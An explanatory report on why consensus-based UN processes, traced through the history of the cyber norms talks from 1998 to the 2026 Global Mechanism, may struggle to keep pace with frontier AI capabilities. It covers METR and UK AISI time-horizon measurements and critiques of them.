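# Slow UN consensus processes and fast-changing frontier AI

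## What are consensus-based UN processes, and what is the problem of pace?

When a new technology raises questions of international security, governments often take them to the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, not laws, and it adopts most of them by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects or asks for a vote. Reaching consensus can take a long time. Talks on how states should behave in cyberspace began with a Russian draft resolution in 1998, and a UN group did not agree on eleven voluntary norms until 2015.

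Governments are now also using the UN to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single general-purpose system can write software, summarise medical research and draft a contract. Which systems count as frontier changes as developers release stronger ones within months, so the systems diplomats have in mind when a negotiation opens may be outdated by the time it closes. The UN has set up two bodies on AI, a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments and others, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

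### From resolution to report

A UN process begins with a draft resolution, usually written by one government. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, describes the steps. The sponsor looks for co-sponsors and formally submits ("tables") the text under an item already on the Assembly's agenda. The Secretariat needs at least three days to process the draft, which includes translating it into the six official languages, and delegations must normally have it a day before they act on it. If the plan costs money, the Secretary-General estimates the amount and the budget committee considers the estimate. These steps are fairly quick. Sponsors spend more time negotiating the wording with other delegations, before or after tabling. On security subjects, most of this happens in the First Committee, one of the Assembly's six main committees.

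The resolution contains the mandate, which tells a UN body what to discuss, for how long, and what to deliver. For example, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021), resolution 75/240 of 31 December 2020, convened a working group for 2021–2025, "acting on a consensus basis". It listed the group's subjects: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures, capacity-building and regular dialogue. It also asked for annual progress reports and a final report at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. A mandate like this fixes the timetable years ahead, but its subjects are broad enough to include new topics. For example, delegates added AI security and safety to their list of threats towards the end of the five years.

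The Assembly has used two kinds of temporary group for such work. In a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Secretary-General picks the participating countries on the suggestion of the UN's disarmament office. According to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025), the choice takes account of geographical and political balance, a country's interest in the topic and how often it has served before. The experts formally sit in a personal capacity, but Ebo and Prizeman, two officials of the disarmament office, observe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that these groups have increasingly become places where governments negotiate. An Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. In 2026 a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced both kinds of group for cybersecurity.

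| | GGE | OEWG | Global Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from 15 to 25 states | All member states | All member states |
| Duration | About one to two years | Five years for the 2021–2025 group | Permanent |
| Meetings | Four sessions | Eleven week-long sessions in 2021–2025 | One plenary week and one week of thematic groups a year |
| Substantive decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
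| Record on cybersecurity | Four of six groups agreed a substantive report | Both groups did | Began in 2026 |

The tally in the last row comes from Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute. They add that five years was longer than usual for a group of this kind. They also counted 3,210 statements by states.

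A successful group produces a report, which the Secretary-General transmits to the Assembly, and the Assembly welcomes or endorses it in a new resolution. In December 2015, for example, the Assembly called on states to be guided by that year's expert report, which contained the eleven norms. If a group fails, the Assembly has almost nothing to endorse, and the next attempt needs a new mandate. After the first cyber GGE failed in 2005, the second did not convene until 2009, according to the table of groups in *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019), from the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

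A permanent forum removes the wait for a new mandate, but states still have to agree. At the Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, the chair proposed to appoint the people who would run its two thematic groups. Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all states to approve the appointments by consensus, while the European Union, the United States and Australia backed the chair. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records that the session ended without settling the matter. The groups' 2026 meetings are scheduled for 7–11 December.

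### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Consensus requires that no state formally object to a text, not that every state agree with it, so a government can let a text pass while disliking much of it. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the cyber working group's final report because of references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but did not block the report. Russia went further in September 2024 over the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration. It proposed an amendment and said it would distance itself from the text if the amendment failed. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to take up the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote.

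*How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide, explains that a single state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 accept the text. Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the same guide. The First Committee, which handles security questions, is an exception. It voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session, by Ebo and Prizeman's count. So states can and do vote on security questions at the UN, but they have resisted voting in the smaller bodies where they work out the substance.

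One practical reason is that nobody can enforce a recommendation, so its effect depends on whether governments choose to follow it, and those that lost a vote have less reason to. The problem is worse in security matters, because an agreement without the major powers does not bind the states that matter most. The standard example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, and none of the nuclear-weapon states took part. France told the First Committee that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons. The treaty's supporters also had other aims, including putting pressure on the nuclear powers, and Ebo and Prizeman count it as a turning point in the influence of states without nuclear weapons. For frontier AI, the comparable absentees would be the few countries where the leading developers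 are based, above all the United States and China.

Other reasons have more to do with power. Under consensus, every delegation holds something close to a veto and can trade it for concessions. According to the UN's guide to the action phase, some large states also prefer to avoid voting, where they count for no more than the smallest member. Mexico has argued in the First Committee that consensus has become a tool for a few states to paralyse negotiations, and in some expert groups a single expert's objection was enough to prevent a report.

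Supporters of a text can get around a blocked consensus if they are willing to proceed without the objectors. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This worked because the treaty was still worth having without those three countries.

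### Norms, declarations and treaties

The speed of a UN process depends as much on what it produces as on how it decides. In UN usage, a norm is a shared, non-binding expectation of how states should behave. One cyber norm, for instance, concerns protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. A political declaration is a document of commitments or aspirations that governments adopt without making it law. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) notes that drafters often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no binding obligations. A declaration's provisions can still become binding over time, as those of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights have as customary law.

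A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Adoption settles the text, but each government must then consent by a formal act, often ratification, which many constitutions require parliament to approve. The treaty usually enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented, and this can take longer than the negotiation. The General Assembly authorised talks on the nuclear ban treaty on 23 December 2016, and the conference adopted the text less than seven months later. The treaty entered into force three and a half years after that, on 22 January 2021. By August 2026, 95 states had signed it and 75 had ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2026).

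Norms avoid that wait because governments can act on them from the day they agree, but governments aren't bound to follow them. Their influence is modest, though greater than critics of "mere words" tend to allow. Louise Marie Hurel explains how it builds in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of expert comments from the London defence think tank RUSI. Diplomats reuse agreed wording from one resolution to the next until it becomes the common reference point, and governments then invoke it against one another. France cited breaches of the UN norms when it first publicly blamed another state for a cyber operation, and Czechia has done the same.

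### The pacing problem

The worry that rules fall behind technology is much older than frontier AI. It is usually called the pacing problem, a name that owes much to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a volume on fields such as genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. A statute stays the same until the legislature amends it, while technology changes more or less continuously. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address "a snapshot" of a technology that is already moving beyond them. Gary Marchant adds that the gap is widening because technology is changing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades.

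One of Marchant's examples shows how a rule's own design can make it go out of date. The US Congress tied the duties of areas with polluted air to a particular ozone standard and made no provision for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Marchant argues that anyone who took scientific progress seriously would have foreseen the mismatch.

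Waiting to regulate a technology until it matters has drawbacks, according to Askland. Technologies become "locked in" as businesses and other systems come to depend on them, so a change that would have been easy at the design stage may later be very hard. Lawmakers who have followed a technology from the start also need less time to understand it when they have to act. Still, Askland grants that the case for waiting has some force, since much early research never needs special rules.

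Most of the book concerns domestic law, so its argument needs some adjustment before it applies to the UN. Congress decides by majority and can compel obedience, yet it still fell behind, so the consensus rule cannot be the only cause of delay. UN texts also tend to be much more general than an ozone standard, so a change in the facts is less likely to make them absurd. The greater danger is probably that the technology will spread without any agreed text.

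### Three delays

"The UN is too slow" can mean several things. David Rejeski, in the same volume, complains of an "interminably long process of issue identification, analysis, recommendations, and implementation". For UN talks, this process can be simplified to three delays: the time to notice a change, the time to agree on a response, and the time to put the response into practice. The cyber talks provide an example of each delay, and the examples differ widely in length.

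States recognized ransomware as a threat fairly quickly. In 2022, a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable computers and demand payment, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and states named ransomware as a threat in the working group's 2023 report. Individual governments knew of the danger earlier, but acknowledging it collectively required consensus. Agreeing on norms took far longer, eleven years from the first expert group in 2004 to 2015. Putting those norms into practice has been slower still. In July 2025, ten years after the norms were agreed, states left a voluntary checklist for carrying them out unfinished and passed it on to the Global Mechanism. The checklist had wide support, but states deferred it as part of a compromise over whether to develop new norms, as Allison Pytlak recounts in the RUSI collection.

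Distinguishing these delays matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better scientific advice helps governments notice a change, but it will not get two rival powers to agree on wording. A small group of like-minded states can agree sooner, but it then has to persuade everyone else to act on the agreement. The delays also don't always occur in order, since a government can adopt a practice at home long before the UN recommends it.

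When these stages run in order, their delays add up. Suppose that noticing takes one year, agreement three and practice two. If some measure of a technology doubles every year, it will have grown 64-fold (2 to the power of 6) between the first change and the working response. A rule that names a particular size or type of system could be useless by then. The growth would matter less to a norm against damaging hospitals or power grids, which applies whatever tool the attacker uses. Whether UN agreement comes too late for frontier AI therefore depends on what is being agreed as well as on the length of the delay. A limit that must be in force before a dangerous system is released has a deadline, but a shared expectation of how states should behave may still be worth having years later.

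## How long did the UN cyber norms take, and where did the time go?

The eleven UN cyber norms of 2015 came seventeen years after Russia's first resolution and eleven years after the first expert group began work. The group that wrote them finished about eighteen months after the resolution that set it up, and spent four weeks of that time in formal session. Ten more years of talks followed, and the final report of July 2025 contains the same eleven norms.

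### From the first resolution to the eleven norms

Russia sought a binding agreement in 1998. James A. Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that Moscow wanted to stop the United States from developing military uses for a technology in which Russia was far behind. States did not reach consensus on a treaty, and the resolution the General Assembly adopted that year only called on them to consider threats to information security. The Assembly asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2001, and the group began work in 2004. Its members discussed disruptive online content and the use of digital technology as a weapon, but they finished without a report, which Lewis attributes to American opposition.

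The second group met in 2009 and 2010 and agreed on a short report, twelve years after the first resolution. The experts recorded a "lack of shared understanding" about norms for states and recommended further dialogue on them, as Kastelic recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026).

The third group went further in 2013, concluding that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes this as the first time the UN talks explicitly recognized that it does. The group also named sovereignty, human rights and the rules on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act.

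The fourth group had twenty members and a Brazilian chair (ICT4Peace, 2015). It met for four one-week sessions, in July 2014 and in January, April and June 2015, according to the UN record of its work. Besides the eleven norms, the experts listed UN Charter principles that matter for cyber operations, including non-intervention and the ban on the use of force.

Lewis gives an example of how they reached agreement. Russia and China would not accept four principles from the law of armed conflict (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) by name among the norms, but they accepted them in the report's section on international law, where they appear without their source. Grigsby noted at the time, in *The 2015 GGE Report*, that much of the language came from earlier reports. Reusing agreed wording lets each group start where the last one stopped, though it also makes a report look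 newer than it is.

### Breakdown and repair, 2016–2021

The fifth group had 25 members and again held four sessions, starting in August 2016. It ended in 2017 without a consensus report. According to *Six years in the making* (2021), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, the talks broke down over proposals to describe in more detail how international law applies to cyber operations. The United States then suggested that each government publish its own view instead, and at least ten had done so by March 2021.

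In December 2018 the Assembly approved two rival resolutions. A Russian one, which created the first Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), passed by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions. An American one, which created a sixth GGE, passed by 138 votes to 12 with 16 abstentions. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) gives these totals, which imply that at least 64 states voted for both. The two groups worked on many of the same issues, which especially burdened small delegations.

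Both groups reached consensus in 2021. Experts from twenty states had written the framework, and the OEWG's report, agreed on 12 March, gave every member state a part in it. The report recommended that governments survey their own efforts to apply the norms and, at Australia's suggestion, singled out healthcare as critical infrastructure. Few delegations liked the result. Iran dissociated itself from parts of the text, and Russia's representative said it "does not make us happy, but it is satisfactory". The smaller GGE finished soon afterwards. Its members added guidance on how to carry out each norm, and noted that international humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought) applies only in armed conflict.

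A second OEWG held its organisational session in June 2021, adopted progress reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. During those four years states set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact in a cyber incident, agreed on eight confidence-building measures and designed the permanent Global Mechanism. They discussed new norms, including some on AI, but adopted none.

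### Weeks in session and years elapsed

Formal negotiation took up very little of this time. The second OEWG held eleven one-week sessions in the 214 weeks between its organisational meeting and its final report, so it was in session for about one week in twenty. Dominioni and Persi Paoli counted 105 meetings and more than 279 hours of recordings, which is about seven working weeks. The gaps between sessions ran from ten weeks to seven months. The earlier groups met even less. If the first three groups held as many sessions as the fourth, the four groups met for a total of about sixteen weeks between 2004 and 2015, or less than 3% of the time.

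These figures leave out a lot of work. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) records that in the last eight months alone, the OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, held four online briefings for delegations, three consultations with companies and other outside groups, and four days of exercises for the new directory. Over the whole period, states submitted 198 working papers. Some of the waiting was also useful. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, credit Gafoor's step-by-step approach with giving governments time to study proposals and find common ground.

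Longer stretches passed with no group at all. No expert group was at work in nine of the seventeen years from 1999 to 2015: 1999 to 2003, 2006 to 2008, and 2011. There was none in 2018 either, after the failure of 2017. Failure made the wait longer. Three full years passed after the first group broke up, whereas the fourth group started the year after the third one reported. Even the handover to the Global Mechanism, a permanent body meant to end such gaps, took a year. The Mechanism held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

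No UN group was negotiating for more than half of the seventeen years before the norms. Governments that want a new group can create one in a single autumn, and in autumn 2018 they created two, so a long gap may mean that they disagreed or had other priorities, rather than that administrative work took all that time.

### Procedure and the successor body

Once a group existed, it spent some of its time on the rules for its own work. The second OEWG failed to adopt a programme of work at its organisational session, although according to Mráz and Filipová the programme itself was not really in dispute. Adopting it would have closed the session, and some delegations feared that the question of which companies, charities and academics could attend would then be hard to reopen. States had kept most of them out of the first OEWG's formal sessions.

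The members settled the question on 22 April 2022 by silence procedure, under which a text stands if nobody objects before a deadline. They formally adopted the arrangement on 25 July 2022, almost fourteen months after the organisational session began. It still allowed any one state to exclude an organisation that lacked existing UN accreditation. The substantive talks continued during the dispute because delegates switched to informal meetings (Marconi and Greco, *Regulating Cyberspace*, 2025). The dispute probably took up more attention than calendar time.

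The argument about what should follow the OEWG lasted much longer, nearly seven years (2019 to 2025) by Christina Rupp's count in the RUSI collection of expert comments. France and the European Union wanted a permanent "Programme of Action" focused on carrying out the existing norms. Russia and its partners wanted to keep the OEWG format, with room to negotiate new rules. In December 2022 the Assembly again adopted both sides' resolutions, the French one by 156 votes to 7 and the Russian one by 112 to 52.

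This time states merged the plans inside the OEWG to avoid creating two parallel bodies. By July 2023 they had agreed on a single permanent forum, and by July 2024 on most of its design. They did not agree on a name until the end, because "Programme of Action" suggested implementation and "OEWG" suggested further rule-making, and each was associated with one side. They settled on "Global Mechanism", which was associated with neither side.

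The Assembly had expressly told the second OEWG to establish a regular dialogue, and many delegations wanted a permanent body most. These aims help explain the six or seven years of talk about the next round of talks, which an outsider might regard as waste. But discussing thematic groups and titles left less time for norms and law.

Bringing in more countries also took time. In the second OEWG, 77 states spoke at the first session and 92 at the ninth, with a marked increase among African states. On most subjects, delegates spent the early sessions reaffirming what earlier groups had agreed. At the last session, many governments still used the first two of five days to repeat long-standing positions, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025). Restating the framework was a way for countries with no seat in 2015 to join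 it, but it was mostly repetition for Russia and the United States, which had been there from the start.

### Disagreements that more time did not settle

The main dispute of 1998 was still unresolved in 2025. Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others argue that voluntary norms are too weak for the threat and that states need new rules, preferably binding ones. The United States, the European Union, Japan and many others say that existing law and the eleven norms are enough, and that governments should focus on applying them. In 2022, and again in 2025, the OEWG's members agreed that developing norms and implementing them were "not mutually exclusive".

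Dominioni and Persi Paoli conclude that this dispute slowed the discussions, especially those on norms and on international law. They name two other obstacles to a more ambitious result: a worsening security environment, including the war in Ukraine, and many governments' fear that new commitments would let others interfere in their domestic affairs.

International law produced a similar stalemate. States have accepted since 2013 that it applies in cyberspace, but they do not agree on how it applies, including when a cyber operation is serious enough to count as a use of force. Lewis doubts that the major powers want an answer. He argues that none of them is willing to give up offensive cyber operations, and that some Western governments were content with the impasse because it preserved their own freedom of action. The talks also routinely left out espionage, and a separate UN process dealt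 with cybercrime. In his view, this made agreement possible, but it also set aside the most important threats.

Meeting time does not seem to have been the main constraint. The group of 2014–15 produced eleven norms in four weeks of sessions. The next group had the same number of sessions and produced nothing. The second OEWG had eleven weeks and added no norms. The comparison is rough because the 2014–15 group had only twenty experts and two earlier reports to build on, while the OEWG had to satisfy the whole UN membership during a major war. Even so, doubling the sessions after 2015 would probably have changed little unless the main powers had also changed their positions.

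### What consensus removed in 2025

The final report of July 2025 went through a first draft and two revisions before adoption. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the versions and records who objected to what. The main losses were these:

| Proposal | What happened to it | Main objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms | Left for further discussion in the Global Mechanism | Russia, Iran |
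| State that a cyber operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one | Deleted | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
| Affirm that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations | Only a passage from 2021 repeated | Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and others |
| Compile and circulate a list of proposed new norms | Dropped from the recommendations | United States, Netherlands, Canada |
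| Promote the use of the technology for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | "Exclusively" deleted | United States, Italy, Brazil, El Salvador |
| Create a thematic group on international law | Dropped | United States, European Union, China |
| Set up a UN fund for training and technical help | Deferred | United States |

Russia and Iran objected to the text that Western commentators most regret losing, but the United States and its allies also had text removed. They opposed the group on international law partly because they feared others would use it to start work on a treaty. Several African governments wanted the group and replied that a discussion need not lead to any particular result.

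The checklist is the clearest case of delay by consensus. States asked the chair to draft it in 2023 and annexed a version to their 2024 report. In 2025 Russia and Iran opposed its adoption, saying that states had not discussed it fully. Yet the group had time to spare. Global Partners Digital notes that it finished unusually early, by 11 a.m. on the last day. Many delegations expressed disappointment at the closing meeting, but the practical loss may be smaller than their reaction suggests. Lewis's RUSI article points out that the checklist set a low standard, with steps as basic as acknowledging receipt of a message, and governments can use the 2024 draft without anyone's permission.

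The adopted text twice repeats that international law, and the Charter in particular, is "applicable and essential" to peace in cyberspace. Global Partners Digital therefore overstates the change when it also writes that the chair removed earlier language reaffirming that international law applies. But the text adds little of substance to that statement, despite five years of increasingly detailed discussion.

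Delegates to the first OEWG had made similar cuts in 2021, when they declined to approve a section that set out their disagreements and reduced a lively debate about disinformation and election interference to general phrases. A consensus report is therefore a poor guide to what states discussed or learned, because it includes only what the most reluctant participants could tolerate.

### What have the norms achieved?

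Devanny (2025) gives the harshest verdict in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He describes the eleven norms as "perfunctory, self-evident truths" at best, and at worst as rules that states break so routinely that they undermine confidence in the whole exercise. He is thinking particularly of three: states should not knowingly let others use their territory for malicious cyber activity, attack critical infrastructure, or attack another country's emergency response teams. Since 2015 cybercrime has grown, and "pre-positioning" (planting hostile software in infrastructure for later use) also seems to have worsened.

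Devanny adds that the diplomats who negotiate the norms do not run cyber operations. Military and intelligence agencies defend their own interests inside each government, or continue their operations regardless of what the diplomats have said. If he is right, a faster process would have produced the same norms earlier without making states behave better.

Lewis is less dismissive, though he too thinks progress stopped long ago. He calls the 2015 agreement the "high-water mark" of the UN cyber talks, and describes the decade that followed as mainly consolidation, in which the rest of the UN's members signed up to what a small group had written. He sees the lack of accountability as the norms' main problem, but still expects them to provide a framework for stability in the long run.

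There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it is self-reported. States have no agreed way to verify whether others follow the norms, so nobody can give a rate of compliance. The UN ran a voluntary survey of implementation in 2023, and Kastelic lists Costa Rica, Kenya, Brazil and Sri Lanka among the countries that have described how they built the norms into their domestic arrangements. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wrote its own checklist. Russia's case illustrates the weakness of self-reporting, because it submitted a review of how its national legislation complies with the norms, yet Devanny cites it as a country that harbours cybercriminals with little damage to its reputation. Fiji, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said in 2025 that the Forum's members were at different stages in putting the norms into practice.

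Two areas show firmer signs of activity, though neither shows that any state has held back from an attack. A growing number of governments, including South Korea and Thailand, have published detailed positions on how international law applies. Talita Dias, in the RUSI collection, considers these positions the OEWG's main legacy on law, although most of the work on them took place outside the formal sessions. Bean reports in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* that the directory of contacts is running and has passed its first communication tests.

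Defenders of the norms measure success differently. Louise Marie Hurel argues that agreed wording becomes a reference point governments can use against one another, and the French and Czech accusations mentioned earlier give her argument some support. The OEWG also gives governments a place to complain. In February 2025 the United States used a session to condemn Chinese pre-positioning in critical infrastructure, and China replied by asking whether the Americans could promise they had never done the same. The exchange did not settle the dispute, but neither government defended the practice.

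Devanny's evidence does not quite prove that the norms failed, because attacks might have increased even more without them. Defenders of the norms also have difficulty showing that they worked, since a norm cited in public accusations may still have no influence on what intelligence agencies do. At most, the record shows that the norms gave governments a common standard for criticism. Governments got most of that benefit in 2015, when the text was agreed, and the later reports extended it to more countries.

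Even Devanny counts one clear success, the training and technical help that richer states give poorer ones. Much of this help comes through bilateral and regional programmes rather than UN meetings. It also depends on money, and he warns that the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the most experienced participants, are cutting their assistance programmes and diplomatic staff.

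## How fast do frontier AI capabilities change?

By the most widely cited measure, the length of software tasks that frontier AI can complete about half the time grew about sixty-fold during the second half of the cyber OEWG's work. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had that success rate on tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, a month after the group adopted its final report, had it on tasks that take a person about three and a half hours.

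These figures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In March 2025 it introduced the measure, called a time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A sixty-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a system sixty times as useful or as dangerous.

### Measuring a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure, which begins with timing people on a set of tasks. The January 2026 set had 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, such as writing a function to a specification. Professional engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks several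 times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter time. If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

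Since both horizons come from the same two numbers, the second is a weak check on the first. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR points out that, as a result, getting better at very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI takes. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and the system may need far less time.

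A tenfold increase on this scale is harder at some points than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range roughly between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon METR put at about an hour. Some of the growth in those years was therefore easier than it looks on the chart. This objection applies less to later growth, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has risen exponentially.

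### Estimates for software and hacking

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When it enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, the long-run figure stayed the same, at 196 days, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, it was 89 days. Growth appeared faster partly because the change of tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

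METR updated the series on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's new collection includes much longer tasks, and most of its figures for how long the tasks take people are estimates. The 3.6-month doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the tasks and models differ, so this is not evidence that progress has slowed.

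The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a similar method to measure hacking ability. In the tasks described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

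In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That was when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

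AISI also used METR's software results to calculate a doubling time for the 80%-success time horizon and got 4.2 months, close to its own figure for hacking. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two series are not fully independent. A critic of METR, replying to readers at the AI news site Transformer, argues that other time-horizon series share the same faults: their figures for how long tasks take humans are often guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them.

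Both organisations have struggled to find hard enough tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Early in 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR insisted that "extremely noisy" was a literal description of the estimate. At that time METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. AISI had six tasks that long, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

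### How far can these figures be trusted?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis on 29 November with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

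The difference arises because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the latest rate. Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones are more serious because they change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled engineers, their times would understate the length of those tasks, and true growth would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Statistical choices can have a similar effect. When METR corrected a mistake in its model early in 2026, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, and those of older systems fell by less.

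None of these checks can show whether success on the tests carries over to ordinary work. METR's November update includes some evidence that it often doesn't. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggests that this is because developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. That method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

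Judgement is improving too, though it is hard to say how fast. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, because there are few of these tasks and people have to mark them by hand.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents a sharper challenge. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own daily work. According to Faisal, Naam found that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon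 grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implies.

Naam's comparison has weak points. He estimates the METR horizons from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using measured horizons. He has little data on Anthropic's models, which may be ahead, and company staff may have given AI some tasks that nobody could have done. He replies to all three objections in an addendum, but a few months of data from one company is limited evidence for a claim about growth.

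Naam's OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). His choice of an 80% threshold also matters. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The 50% horizon on that work is therefore probably around two hours, many times longer than Naam's 16 minutes. Results also varied greatly by type of work. The agents scored 79% on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

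A fixed gap between AI performance on tests and on real work would make little difference. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the latest rate AI would reach any given level on real work around 18 months after reaching it on tests, which is not long for a UN working group. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay keeps growing and METR's doubling time does not apply to real work.

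Other measures conflict on whether progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI tracks how well its models, before later training, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but two indices of overall capability show no similar acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which the prediction error does not capture.

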